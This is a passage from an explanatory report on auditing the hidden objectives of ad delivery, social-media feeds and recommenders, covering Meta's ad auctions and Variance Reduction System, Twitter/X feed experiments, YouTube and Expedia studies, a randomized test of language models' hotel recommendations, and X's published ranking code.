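With paired ads, auditors can detect that the platform treats two ads differently, but they can't tell which term of the auction rule causes the difference. Meta may predict different action rates for the two ads, assign them different quality scores, or bid differently on the advertiser's behalf. Auditors give both ads the same budget, but they can't see or control the bid for each person. In the example with a 2% click rate for everyone, Meta could produce an all-male audience by bidding 10 for men and 5 for women.

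Even the meanings of Facebook's terms have shifted. Its help pages, as Ali and colleagues quote them, described the estimated action rate as how well an ad was performing with users in general, and included the prediction of a particular person's interest in quality and relevance. In the 2025 account by Imana, Shen and their co-authors, the action rate is the prediction about a particular person, and the quality score describes the ad.

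One experiment comes close to separating the terms. In the jobs study, Imana and colleagues first told Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, for instance by applying. They then repeated the tests with the "reach" setting, which is meant to show the ad to as many people as possible. The skew shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine tests, so the advertiser's choice of objective accounts for at most part of it. If the desired action under "reach" is just seeing the ad, the estimated action rate should hardly vary between people, and the remaining skew would have to come from the quality score or the bids. But that premise is a guess about how Meta calculates the rate, and an advertiser can't check it.

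We also don't know whether the predictions are accurate. Men may click more often on ads for Domino's, and The Intercept (2021) quotes Korolova as accepting that users' past behavior may have caused the skew. Facebook was maximizing clicks successfully if its predictions were accurate, and badly, on the basis of a stereotype, if they weren't. An auditor who compares the click rates of the men and women who saw the ad has the same selection problem as Lambrecht and Tucker. Showing the ad to a random sample would solve it, but an advertiser can't switch off Meta's optimization.

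All these results fit a system that maximizes total value and has no demographic goal, but they would also fit one with a small hidden bonus for showing certain ads to certain groups. The difference matters less in law than for inferring the system's objective. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which Imana and colleagues apply to education ads, a large difference in outcomes can be enough to require a company to justify its practice, whatever the cause.

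### A constraint with published targets

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which limits how far an ad's audience may differ from a target. Meta later extended the system voluntarily to employment and credit ads. The system gave auditors a rare chance to test a constraint whose purpose and formula they already knew.

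The target is the eligible ratio. For each group, it is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the ad's potential audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. With $e_g$ for the eligible ratio of group $g$ and $d_g$ for its delivery ratio, the settlement defines

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

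If men and women each make up half of the eligible impressions and the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the target.

The settlement requires Meta to keep the gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the race variance to 10% or less for 81% of them. For a stricter limit of 5%, the targets are 84.5% of ads for gender and 61% for race. Meta doesn't ask users their race and estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes.

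The system changes who sees an ad by multiplying its bid. The ad worth 0.25 for men and 0.15 for women loses among women to a rival worth 0.20. Raising its bid for women by 60%, from 10 to 16, makes it worth 16 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, so it wins among them too. The real system doesn't receive anyone's gender or race. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the ad's variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target.

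An external reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks that Meta complies. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Every four months, Meta supplies the eligible and actual impressions for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, along with its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and counts how many ads meet the limits. It runs no test ads, has no access to Meta's internal data and receives no data on costs. Meta also adds random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy and does not disclose how much. Guidehouse therefore has little means of checking the figures Meta supplies.

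Full compliance would still leave room for large disparities. An ad that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times has an even split of impressions. The targets are also based on the number of ads, not the number of people who see them, so Meta could meet them with small campaigns and exempt the biggest. Using data on 32,867 political ads, and assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly, Imana and colleagues estimated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would free 78.9% of all impressions from the limit. They present no evidence that Meta exempts the largest ads.

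### Switching the constraint on with a label

To see the effect of the system, Imana and colleagues needed to run the same ad with and without it. They couldn't do this with housing ads, which advertisers must label as housing. But Meta doesn't seem to reject other ads labeled as housing, so the researchers bought two copies of each ad and put the housing label on one.

The study used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. It tested each ad for gender and for race on three audiences, which makes 36 pairs of copies. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The two copies in a pair went to separate audiences with the same demographic make-up so that they wouldn't compete with each other. As a result, they may have faced different competing ads, a problem that the earlier paired tests avoided.

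The system met the settlement's requirements. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases without the system, and the system reduced it to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 cases without the system.

Alongside the improvement, the copies with the housing label reached 9.82% fewer people on average across all the pairs, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. For the hair product, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, reach fell in both comparison groups in four of six tests. A constraint on proportions permits this, because showing the ad to fewer Black users brings the audience closer to the target even if no more white users see it.

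The target didn't require the higher cost. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. But ordinary advertisers can't easily copy the method. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run their careers ad as separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the campaigns because federal law doesn't allow job ads aimed at one gender.

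#### A looser limit for jobs and credit

Meta had said that employment and credit ads use the same system as housing ads. The researchers checked this by running the hair product ad under each label:

| Label | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The ad's content and budget were the same each time, so the label most likely caused the differences. If all three labels had imposed the same limit, the employment and credit copies should also have ended up near 43%. Meta evidently allows these ads to stray further from the target. The settlement's limits bind Meta only for housing ads, and Meta has published no limits for employment or credit ads.

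The test shows that the constraint is looser, but not how. Meta might allow a larger variance for every employment and credit ad, or it might apply the housing limit to a smaller share of them that didn't include this ad. Testing one ad on three audiences can't distinguish these possibilities. Testing several dozen different ads might, because exemptions would leave some ads close to the target and others far from it, while a higher limit would affect them all.

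#### An estimated target

The main weakness of the study is that outsiders can't see the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average delivery ratio of their own housing-labeled ads, which gave 42% for Black users and 45% for men. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the system hits its target and then finds that the ads are close to it. If the system were steering every ad toward the same wrong ratio, the measured variance would still be low.

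The researchers could partly check the estimates. They had uploaded balanced lists of voters, but Meta couldn't match every name to an account. About 43% of the matched accounts belonged to Black users and 45% to men, very close to the estimates. But the eligible ratio counts impressions, not accounts, so it would be higher for Black users if they saw more ads per person.

Suppose the true ratio was 50%, which would require Black users in the sample to see about a third more ads each than white users. The variance would then be 6% to 7% for ads with the housing label and 5% to 10% for ads with the employment and credit labels, all within the housing limit. The conclusion that the employment and credit ads exceeded 10% therefore depends on the estimated target. The gap of more than ten points between the labels is stronger evidence that Meta treats them differently, because it doesn't depend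 on that estimate.

### Users whose gender the platform doesn't know

The audits of Meta involved people whose gender or race was on record. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied Google's search ads, where the advertiser's report labels each viewer male, female or unknown. Google infers the first two labels from users' settings and browsing. Many people search without logging in, which leaves Google with little information for inferring their gender.

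The researchers worked with a US state agency that was advertising a website for small businesses. Women own fewer of the state's businesses than men, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally. Data from April to November 2024 showed a consistent skew towards users Google labeled male. Splitting the budget between men and women would have corrected this, but it would have excluded everyone whose gender Google lists as unknown, because Google lets advertisers target users labeled male or female but doesn't let them target unknown users directly.

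Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included users of unknown gender alongside campaigns for labeled men and women, and ran it in early 2025. The split reduced the skew without the full extra cost of targeting every viewer by gender. They argue that including these users also matters for fairness, because people with little online history tend to be poorer and non-binary people are more likely to lack a gender label.

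Missing labels also limit what an audit can establish. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad, and the platform labels 450 of them male, 350 female and 200 unknown. Men make up 56% of the labeled viewers. If the labels are correct and every unknown viewer is either a man or a woman, the true share of men could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the ad may have reached more women than men. More impressions would not narrow this range.

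## What do audits of feeds and recommendations reveal about ranking goals?

An auditor of advertising can buy two ads and compare who sees them. The posts in an ordinary feed come from other people, so auditors of feeds often compare two versions of the same person's feed instead. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, made this fairly easy because its users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from the accounts they followed.

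### What people see and what they say they want

Smitha Milli and colleagues used this choice in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets of their algorithmic feed. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then rated these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning and any hostility towards a political side.

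The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithmic feed scored higher than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
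| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row is the strongest evidence about the objective. A feed optimized for users' stated preferences, with only random prediction errors, should satisfy those preferences better than a feed that doesn't use them. Twitter's algorithmic feed did worse on political tweets, so something else must have influenced which ones it selected. Engagement is the obvious candidate, since the company's own tests had found that the algorithmic feed increased the time people spent on the platform.

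The ratings can't show which kind of engagement mattered in the ranking. A feed that ranked tweets by likes, replies or reading time would become angrier if anger increased whichever measure it used.

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithmic feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms favor algorithms that bring users back and pleasant feelings should do that. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including both happiness and anger. The prediction depended on a theory of what brings people back as well as an assumption about the company's goal, so the assumption may still be correct and the theory wrong.

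They also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each participant most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mainly because people had screened out tweets from the other side and attacks on their own. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's feed. The comparison is rough because a real platform would choose from far more than twenty tweets, and Twitter had already selected about half of these for engagement.

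### Switching the algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to stay on one of its two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They ran the experiment without the company's cooperation. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some and on for others.

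Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. On average, posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological one. The mix of posts differed too. (The categories overlap, because some describe a post's politics and others describe the account.)

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
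|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X than those who stayed. Their opinions on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

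Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. The estimate is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a leftward shift as large as the earlier rightward shift. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on started following more conservative activists, and by the end their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also differ from the other participants in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control, which could partly explain the asymmetry.

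The change in opinions is important for politics, but it is weak evidence of what X maximizes. The rise in use is more relevant because one would expect it from a feed that optimizes engagement, although many other rankings would probably also lead to more use than chronological order.

The finding about follows also matters for audits that compare a person's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Someone who has used the algorithm for years follows some accounts only because it once recommended them, so it has shaped their chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds will probably understate how much the algorithm has changed what they see.

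### Is a political tilt a political aim?

X's feed could favor conservative posts because somebody at the company wants it to, or because those posts attract more engagement. As with the kettle shop's hidden bonus, an outsider who sees only the order of the posts can't tell a political bonus from higher predicted engagement.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for other explanations in the data Milli and her co-authors published. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 would see each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained viewers in the algorithmic feed, and left-leaning accounts lost them.

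They then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts that controlled for follower count, verification, the use of links and pictures, and how much of an account's output was political. It also included the share of the account's tweets that a language model judged to be agitating, and whether Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, had replied to the account or reposted it. In this regression, leaning right made no difference, but left-leaning accounts still lost viewers compared with neutral ones. Agitating tweets were associated with more viewers. A reply or repost from Musk had the strongest association, about 1.5 extra viewers among the 376 participants.

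An engagement objective would produce a link between agitation and reach, since people react to provocation. The regression still can't rule out a political aim. Musk interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. If the company had boosted accounts close to its owner, the right would have gained an advantage that appears in the regression as an effect of Musk's attention. Or he may have replied to accounts that were already spreading. His own account would have reached 94 of the participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the algorithmic one, which could be due to his popularity or to a special rule.

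The remaining loss for left-leaning accounts is just as ambiguous. It might be a political penalty, or these accounts may share some other trait that was measured badly or not at all. The researchers checked the agitation labels against only 200 tweets, which one of them had judged by hand, and found moderate agreement.

Part of the tilt may come from how the algorithm treats news, regardless of its politics. In the data that Gauthier and colleagues collected, liberal news posts fell from 8.5% of the chronological feed to 3.7% of the algorithmic one, and conservative news posts fell from 3.2% to 1.3%. Each side lost a little over half of its news posts, but liberal news started with a larger share, so the feed lost more of it. The reason may be that news posts often link to other sites, since the regression found that accounts that often posted such links lost viewers. A system optimized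 to keep people on the platform would demote these posts whatever their politics. But a company could also have chosen to demote news because it disliked the politics of most news organizations.

Comparing users by party doesn't reveal the ranking goal either. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The increase for Democrats is consistent with optimizing engagement, even though such a feed might be expected to show them fewer conservative posts, because an angry reply also counts as engagement. Democrats also follow few conservatives, so almost any selection of posts from strangers would raise the share.

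Twitter's own researchers found a tilt towards the mainstream right well before Musk bought the company. This is some evidence against one version of the political explanation, because his views can't have caused that tilt, although they may have added to it later.

To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need to change a post's politics without changing its predicted engagement. They could publish the same provocative text about a politician from each party, using matched new accounts, and recruit readers to respond to both at the same rate. Equal reach would be good evidence against a political bonus of any size, but unequal reach would be harder to interpret because the system's predictions also depend on how millions of other people reacted to similar posts. A sudden change in reach would be more informative. If conservative posts gained reach overnight while people reacted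 to them as before, the likely cause would be a change in the company's rules, though the new rule might not mention politics.

### Separating the algorithm from its users

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. An auditor who looked at this person's feed would find very little variety and might blame the algorithm. The paper describes a recommendation as

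$$A(D, \tau),$$

where $A$ is the algorithm, $D$ is the data from all the users it learned from, and $\tau$ is what it knows about this particular user. A narrow feed may be due to any of the three. To learn about $A$, the auditor has to ask what it would recommend if $D$ or $\tau$ were different.

One such question is whether a user can reach a given item, such as a job advertisement in a new industry, by changing a limited number of past ratings or clicks. Another is how much a user's recommendations change when a few other people behave differently. An outsider can investigate the first question with test accounts, but the second usually requires access to the training data or enough accounts to influence it.

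Audit results may also depend on how the recommender works rather than on what it is for. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared two common types of recommender in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. Users were more able to reach what they wanted with a model that represents each user and item as a list of numbers than with a neural network that processes their history in sequence. They were also more exposed to other users' behavior with the first model. A regulator who found that users had little control over a feed therefore could not conclude that the company had intended this.

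YouTube is the best-known case of users' behavior confounding an audit. Early studies suggested that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later research cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, so their own choices may explain much of what they watched.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used what they call counterfactual bots, as described by Efstratiou and colleagues, to separate users' own choices from the influence of YouTube's recommendations. The researchers run sock-puppet accounts in pairs. One behaves like a particular real user, and the other follows the platform's recommendations at random. Suppose both start with the same viewing history, and the real user's next 100 videos include 40 partisan ones. If the account following recommendations watches 25 partisan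 videos, the user was seeking out more of them than YouTube was offering. If it watches 60, the recommendations were pushing the user toward more partisan videos than they would have chosen.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) lists the counterfactual-bot study among earlier audits that found recommenders offering centrist content to partisan users. It also cites an apparently opposite result from Haroon and colleagues, who trained accounts in five political positions from left to right and found that YouTube consistently recommended videos matching each account's position. The two results are compatible because Haroon and colleagues compared artificial accounts with one another, whereas the counterfactual bots provide a comparison with a real person. An account that has watched 100 right-wing videos may get more right-wing recommendations than a left-wing account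 does, and still get fewer than a committed right-wing viewer would choose unaided.

### What artificial accounts leave out

Ye and colleagues audited X by running 120 accounts for about six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and collecting 9.79 million tweets. They wanted to study posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which by then made up about half of a typical feed. These posts have no chronological version to compare with, so the researchers built a baseline. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning news outlets and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced selection, and 30 followed nobody.

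Compared with the balanced accounts, both partisan groups saw more from accounts on their own side and less from the other. The accounts that followed nobody saw a selection that leaned right, but this may reflect what was popular rather than a political preference in the algorithm. The system had no political history to use for these accounts, so it had to rely on something else, such as what was popular with everyone. If right-leaning posts were attracting more engagement that autumn, a feed without any political rule would have leaned right too.

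The usual objection to such audits is that artificial accounts are unlike real users. These accounts followed only news outlets, parties and politicians, while real people also follow friends, athletes and comedians. The accounts also never liked or replied to anything. Ye and colleagues chose this design because interactions create feedback that makes accounts hard to compare, and because non-political follows would have obscured the political effects. As a result, if X ranks posts by predicted engagement, the audit observed how it does so when it has almost no engagement history to learn from.

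Decisions made after data collection can matter as much. Ye and colleagues gave more weight to tweets near the top of a feed, assuming that the top fifth gets 70% of people's attention. They took this figure from research on how views are spread across videos on TikTok and YouTube. In a feed of 500 tweets, their formula puts about 70% of the total weight on tweets below 30th place. But a study that Milli and colleagues cite found that Twitter users viewed an average of 30 tweets per session. An auditor who counted only the first 30 might find that different authors benefit.

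Their measure of amplification also depends on an arbitrary constant. It compares how often an author appears per 1,000 tweets in two groups of feeds, after adding 1 to both figures to avoid dividing by zero. If an author's figure is 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the measure gives an increase of 36%. If another author's figures are 10 and 50, it gives 364%, although both authors appear five times as often in the second group as in the first. The measure suits an auditor who cares mainly about prominent accounts, but not one who wants to know how the algorithm treats unknown ones.

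Pitenin cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that auditors often don't disclose or explain such choices, and his own data on AI assistants and restaurants show how results can depend on them. At first, venues listed in an open Foursquare database seemed to have 1.7 times the odds of being recommended. After he corrected errors in how his software matched names in the answers to real venues, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

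### Rankings built for a known goal

Another approach is to construct the ranking that would maximize a particular goal and compare it with the platform's ranking. This works well for online shops because some of their possible goals, such as revenue and the number of sales, are measurable.

An audit can distinguish two ranking goals only where they require different orders. Suppose a site lists two hotels. The cheap one costs $100 and gets 6 bookings per 100 visitors in first place, or 2 in second. The expensive one costs $200 and gets 2 bookings in first place, or 1 in second. Putting the cheap hotel first sells 7 rooms for $800, while putting the expensive one first sells 4 rooms for $600. A site that puts the cheap hotel first could therefore be maximizing either bookings or revenue. If the expensive hotel would instead get 4 bookings in first place, putting it there sells 6 rooms for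 $1,000. Maximizing revenue now requires a different order from maximizing bookings, so the site's choice shows which goal it favors.

Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, carried out the full calculation for the travel site Expedia. The data cover about 166,000 searches in 2012 and 2013, and Expedia listed the hotels in random order in roughly 30% of them. The random order is essential because hotels at the top of an ordinary list may sell well only because they are good. The random lists showed that moving a hotel up increases its bookings more if it is cheap or generally attractive.

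Greminger used these searches to estimate a model of how people scroll, click and book. With it, he simulated two rankings, one designed to maximize revenue and the other to maximize the benefit to consumers. The consumer ranking is also close to the one that would produce the most bookings. The table compares both with Expedia's own ranking from that period. All figures are changes from a random order.

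| | Expedia's ranking | Ranking for consumers | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Benefit to a consumer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Greminger studied how much the goals conflict and did not try to infer Expedia's. The ratio of extra bookings to extra revenue is about 2.1 for the consumer ranking, 0.9 for the revenue ranking and 1.3 for Expedia's. This is weak evidence that Expedia pursues a mixture of goals, because its effects are so small that a slight error in the model could change the ratio completely. Its ranking might also be an unsuccessful attempt at either goal. The model also assumes that Expedia earned the same percentage on every booking. If some hotels paid a higher commission, a ranking that maximized Expedia's income would differ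 from both simulated rankings.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about how people search. In Greminger's model, consumers discover hotels as they scroll, and both simulated rankings improve every outcome, except that the consumer ranking does not improve the average price. Two earlier studies of the same data assumed that consumers see the whole list at once, and found larger conflicts between revenue and consumer benefit. Greminger's model fits the bookings better. If it is right, the two goals lead to fairly similar results, which is good for consumers but makes it harder for an auditor to tell which goal a site is pursuing.

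### Randomizing what a recommender sees

An auditor can better estimate how much weight a system gives each attribute by writing the options as well as observing the choice. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) did this with twelve language models, ranging from small open ones to commercial Claude and Gemini models. Each prompt described a traveler and five invented hotels, and asked which one to book. The researchers randomized each hotel's place in the list, guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, chain membership and eco-certification, as well as whether its managers answered reviews. They tested each model on about 3,000 sets of hotels.

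Because chance decided which hotel had which features, the average difference in how often the models chose hotels with and without a feature measures that feature's effect:

| Change to a hotel | Effect on its chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
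| Latest review from 3 days ago instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
| Managers answer reviews | +0.1 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |

List position also mattered, although it gives no information about the hotel. A hotel in first place had an advantage of about 2.9 points over the average of the other four places. A hotel lost 30 points when its price was $120 higher, or about 0.25 points per dollar, so first place was worth as much as a price cut of just under $12 a night.

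This figure averages over price levels and models. A hotel lost about 21 points from the first $60 of the price increase but only about 9 from the next $60, so first place was worth roughly $8 among cheap hotels and $20 among expensive ones. Position had almost no effect on most models' choices, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points. The effect of eco-certification ranged from almost nothing to 30 points across models.

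Nobody programmed these weights into the models, so they describe an effective objective, and only for this task. They also changed with the traveler described in the prompt. Eco-certification was worth about $65 a night for a couple who cared about sustainability and $37 for a family on a budget.

The models also explained each recommendation. For each model, Baig and colleagues ranked the features by how often its explanations mentioned them and, separately, by how much they affected its choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Almost no explanation mentioned list position. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its explanations, although brand had very little influence across the models as a whole. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have learned that ratings and prices matter, but would have missed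 the bias towards the top of the list.

### Why feeds are harder to test

In the hotel experiment, the auditors wrote all the information the model had about the options, so they could change a price from $129 to $249 and leave the rest alone. An auditor who writes a test post on X can add a picture or change the wording, but can't set the predicted chance of a reply to 3% while keeping the predicted chance of a like at 5%. X calculates these predictions from the reader's history and other people's reactions, and any change to the post is likely to affect several of them at once. A test account's history also grows with every interaction, so an early test can influence a later one, whereas each prompt in the hotel experiment started afresh.

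Even a large change in ranking weights could be hard to detect from outside. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that X's published weight for replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026. This change should have lowered the ranking of posts that provoke arguments, but the news and users' behavior were changing at the same time.

The hotel experiment covers only the last step of a real recommendation. Baig and colleagues gave the model all five hotels, but an assistant that searches the web has to find a hotel before it can choose it. Pitenin examined this earlier step by listing every café, restaurant and bar in two areas of Bali, 4,776 in all. Four assistants with web search never recommended 85.6% of them in any answer. Even among venues with at least 50 ratings, 72.6% never appeared.

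After accounting for the number of reviews and other factors, Pitenin found no positive association between a venue's star rating and whether it appeared at all. Among the venues that appeared, those with higher ratings were more likely to be named first. These are correlations, unlike the effects in the hotel experiment, but they suggest that a restaurant owner who read only that experiment would overestimate how much a better rating helps. The rating may matter a lot when an assistant compares a handful of candidates but very little when it selects them.

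## What do source code and internal records show that outside audits missed?

Auditors rarely find out whether they inferred a system's goals correctly. In three cases, part of the answer later became public. X published code for its feed, US regulators quoted Amazon's internal records in a lawsuit, and a former Facebook employee leaked a large set of company documents.

### What a reply was worth in 2023

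Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. Elon Musk promised that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer).

The feed ranked tweets by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and a file that accompanied the code listed the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Compared with a like, a reply therefore counted 27 times as much, or 150 times as much if the tweet's author then engaged with it.

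If the model predicted a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, the like would add 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score and the reply would add 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.0675. So replies could add more to a tweet's score than likes, even when a like was ten times as likely as a reply.

Readers disagreed about the weights even when they had the code. Solomon Messing of CSMaP, a research center at New York University, wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets, which would be 54 likes. Twitter replaced its original list of weights soon after publishing it, which may be why "27" refers to retweets in some reports and to likes in others.

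One of the reactions collected in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) gave the opposite order, with a boost of 30 for likes, 20 for retweets and 1 for replies. This is probably because the code contained two rankers, as pashanomics noticed in *Twitter Algorithm Review*. The "light" ranker, which narrows the candidates, favored likes and retweets, while the "heavy" ranker, which orders what remains, favored replies. Replies could not help a tweet that the light ranker had already dropped, so likes may have mattered more than the ratio of 27 suggests.

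### How the feed audits compare

Researchers had identified the broad goal correctly. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the feeds for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* in February 2023, weeks before the code was released, and their results suggested that the algorithm optimized for engagement rather than users' stated wishes. After the release, the Knight First Amendment Institute described it as "a standard engagement prediction algorithm".

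Feed audits did much worse at estimating the relative weights of different kinds of engagement. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment that summer, posts in the algorithmic feed had on average 4.8 times as many likes and 5.0 times as many comments as posts in the chronological feed. An auditor with these figures might have concluded that the feed weighted likes and comments about equally, although the weights published a few months earlier differed by a factor of 27. Popular posts attract both likes and comments, so a feed that selects for either will show posts with more of both.

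With the default settings of March 2023, the feed also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Efstratiou and colleagues had controlled for verification in their regression, but a regression can't easily separate such a boost from other differences between paying and non-paying users.

Musk's account would have reached almost twice as many participants in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one, but it is less clear whether a special rule explains the difference. The newsletter Platformer, citing unnamed employees, reported in February 2023 that engineers had multiplied the scores of his tweets by 1,000. Musk called the report bogus.

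The code published in March contained labels for tweets by Musk, by Republicans and by Democrats. Twitter said it used them only for statistics. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, later described earlier versions of the code as directly revealing a preference for Musk's posts. The labels alone don't show such a preference, because a label has no effect unless a rule uses it. But engineers could have removed such a rule before publication, so the published code doesn't clear the company either.

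### Reading the code backwards

For their code-level audit of November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer used the repository that Twitter had opened in 2023, in the version that X left after a major update in September 2025. It holds about 615,000 lines of code, so they did not read it from top to bottom. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the component that made it, and then to the data behind that component, until the trail either ended inside the code or left it. Along the way they checked that the current product actually called the code they were reading. They sorted the components into four classes:

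| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| II | The rule, but not the values X uses | The ranking weights |
| III | Only a request to an outside service | The model that predicts engagement |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed |

They found 13 dead ends on the live path, where the running code depends on something X did not publish. These include the ranking model and the values of the 30 ranking weights, which X sets elsewhere and which are all zero in the public code. Taken literally, that code would give every post the same score. An auditor can see which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards, so a careful audit of the 2025 code reveals less about what X rewards than the short list of weights from 2023.

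The 2025 update also added Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. Grok can label posts as spam, violent, low quality or "slop". The code filters out posts with some of these labels, but it doesn't show what qualifies as spam. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite a "safety blocklist" in Muse, Meta's AI agent, that included nytimes.com and bbc.com.

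Another Grok label marks posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for statistics only, and nothing in the release uses it to rank posts. But the system can record how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received, and outsiders can't tell what else X does with these counts.

Someone searching the released code for suspicious passages could easily report a rule that X has stopped using. The 2025 release still contains parts of three pipelines from 2023 that the current product no longer calls. They refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and the engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made this mistake themselves if they hadn't checked which code the product calls. Their check covers only the pipelines in the release, and X may run different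 ones.

The boosts for paying users show how such changes can hide a rule. In the 2025 version, the boosts are gone or remain only in unused code. But the ranking model still receives the author's verification status as an input, so a paid checkmark may raise a post's score by an amount the model has learned. To measure that effect, an auditor would now need to run the model twice on the same post, with and without the checkmark, rather than look up the number 4 in the code as in 2023.

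### The separate release of January 2026

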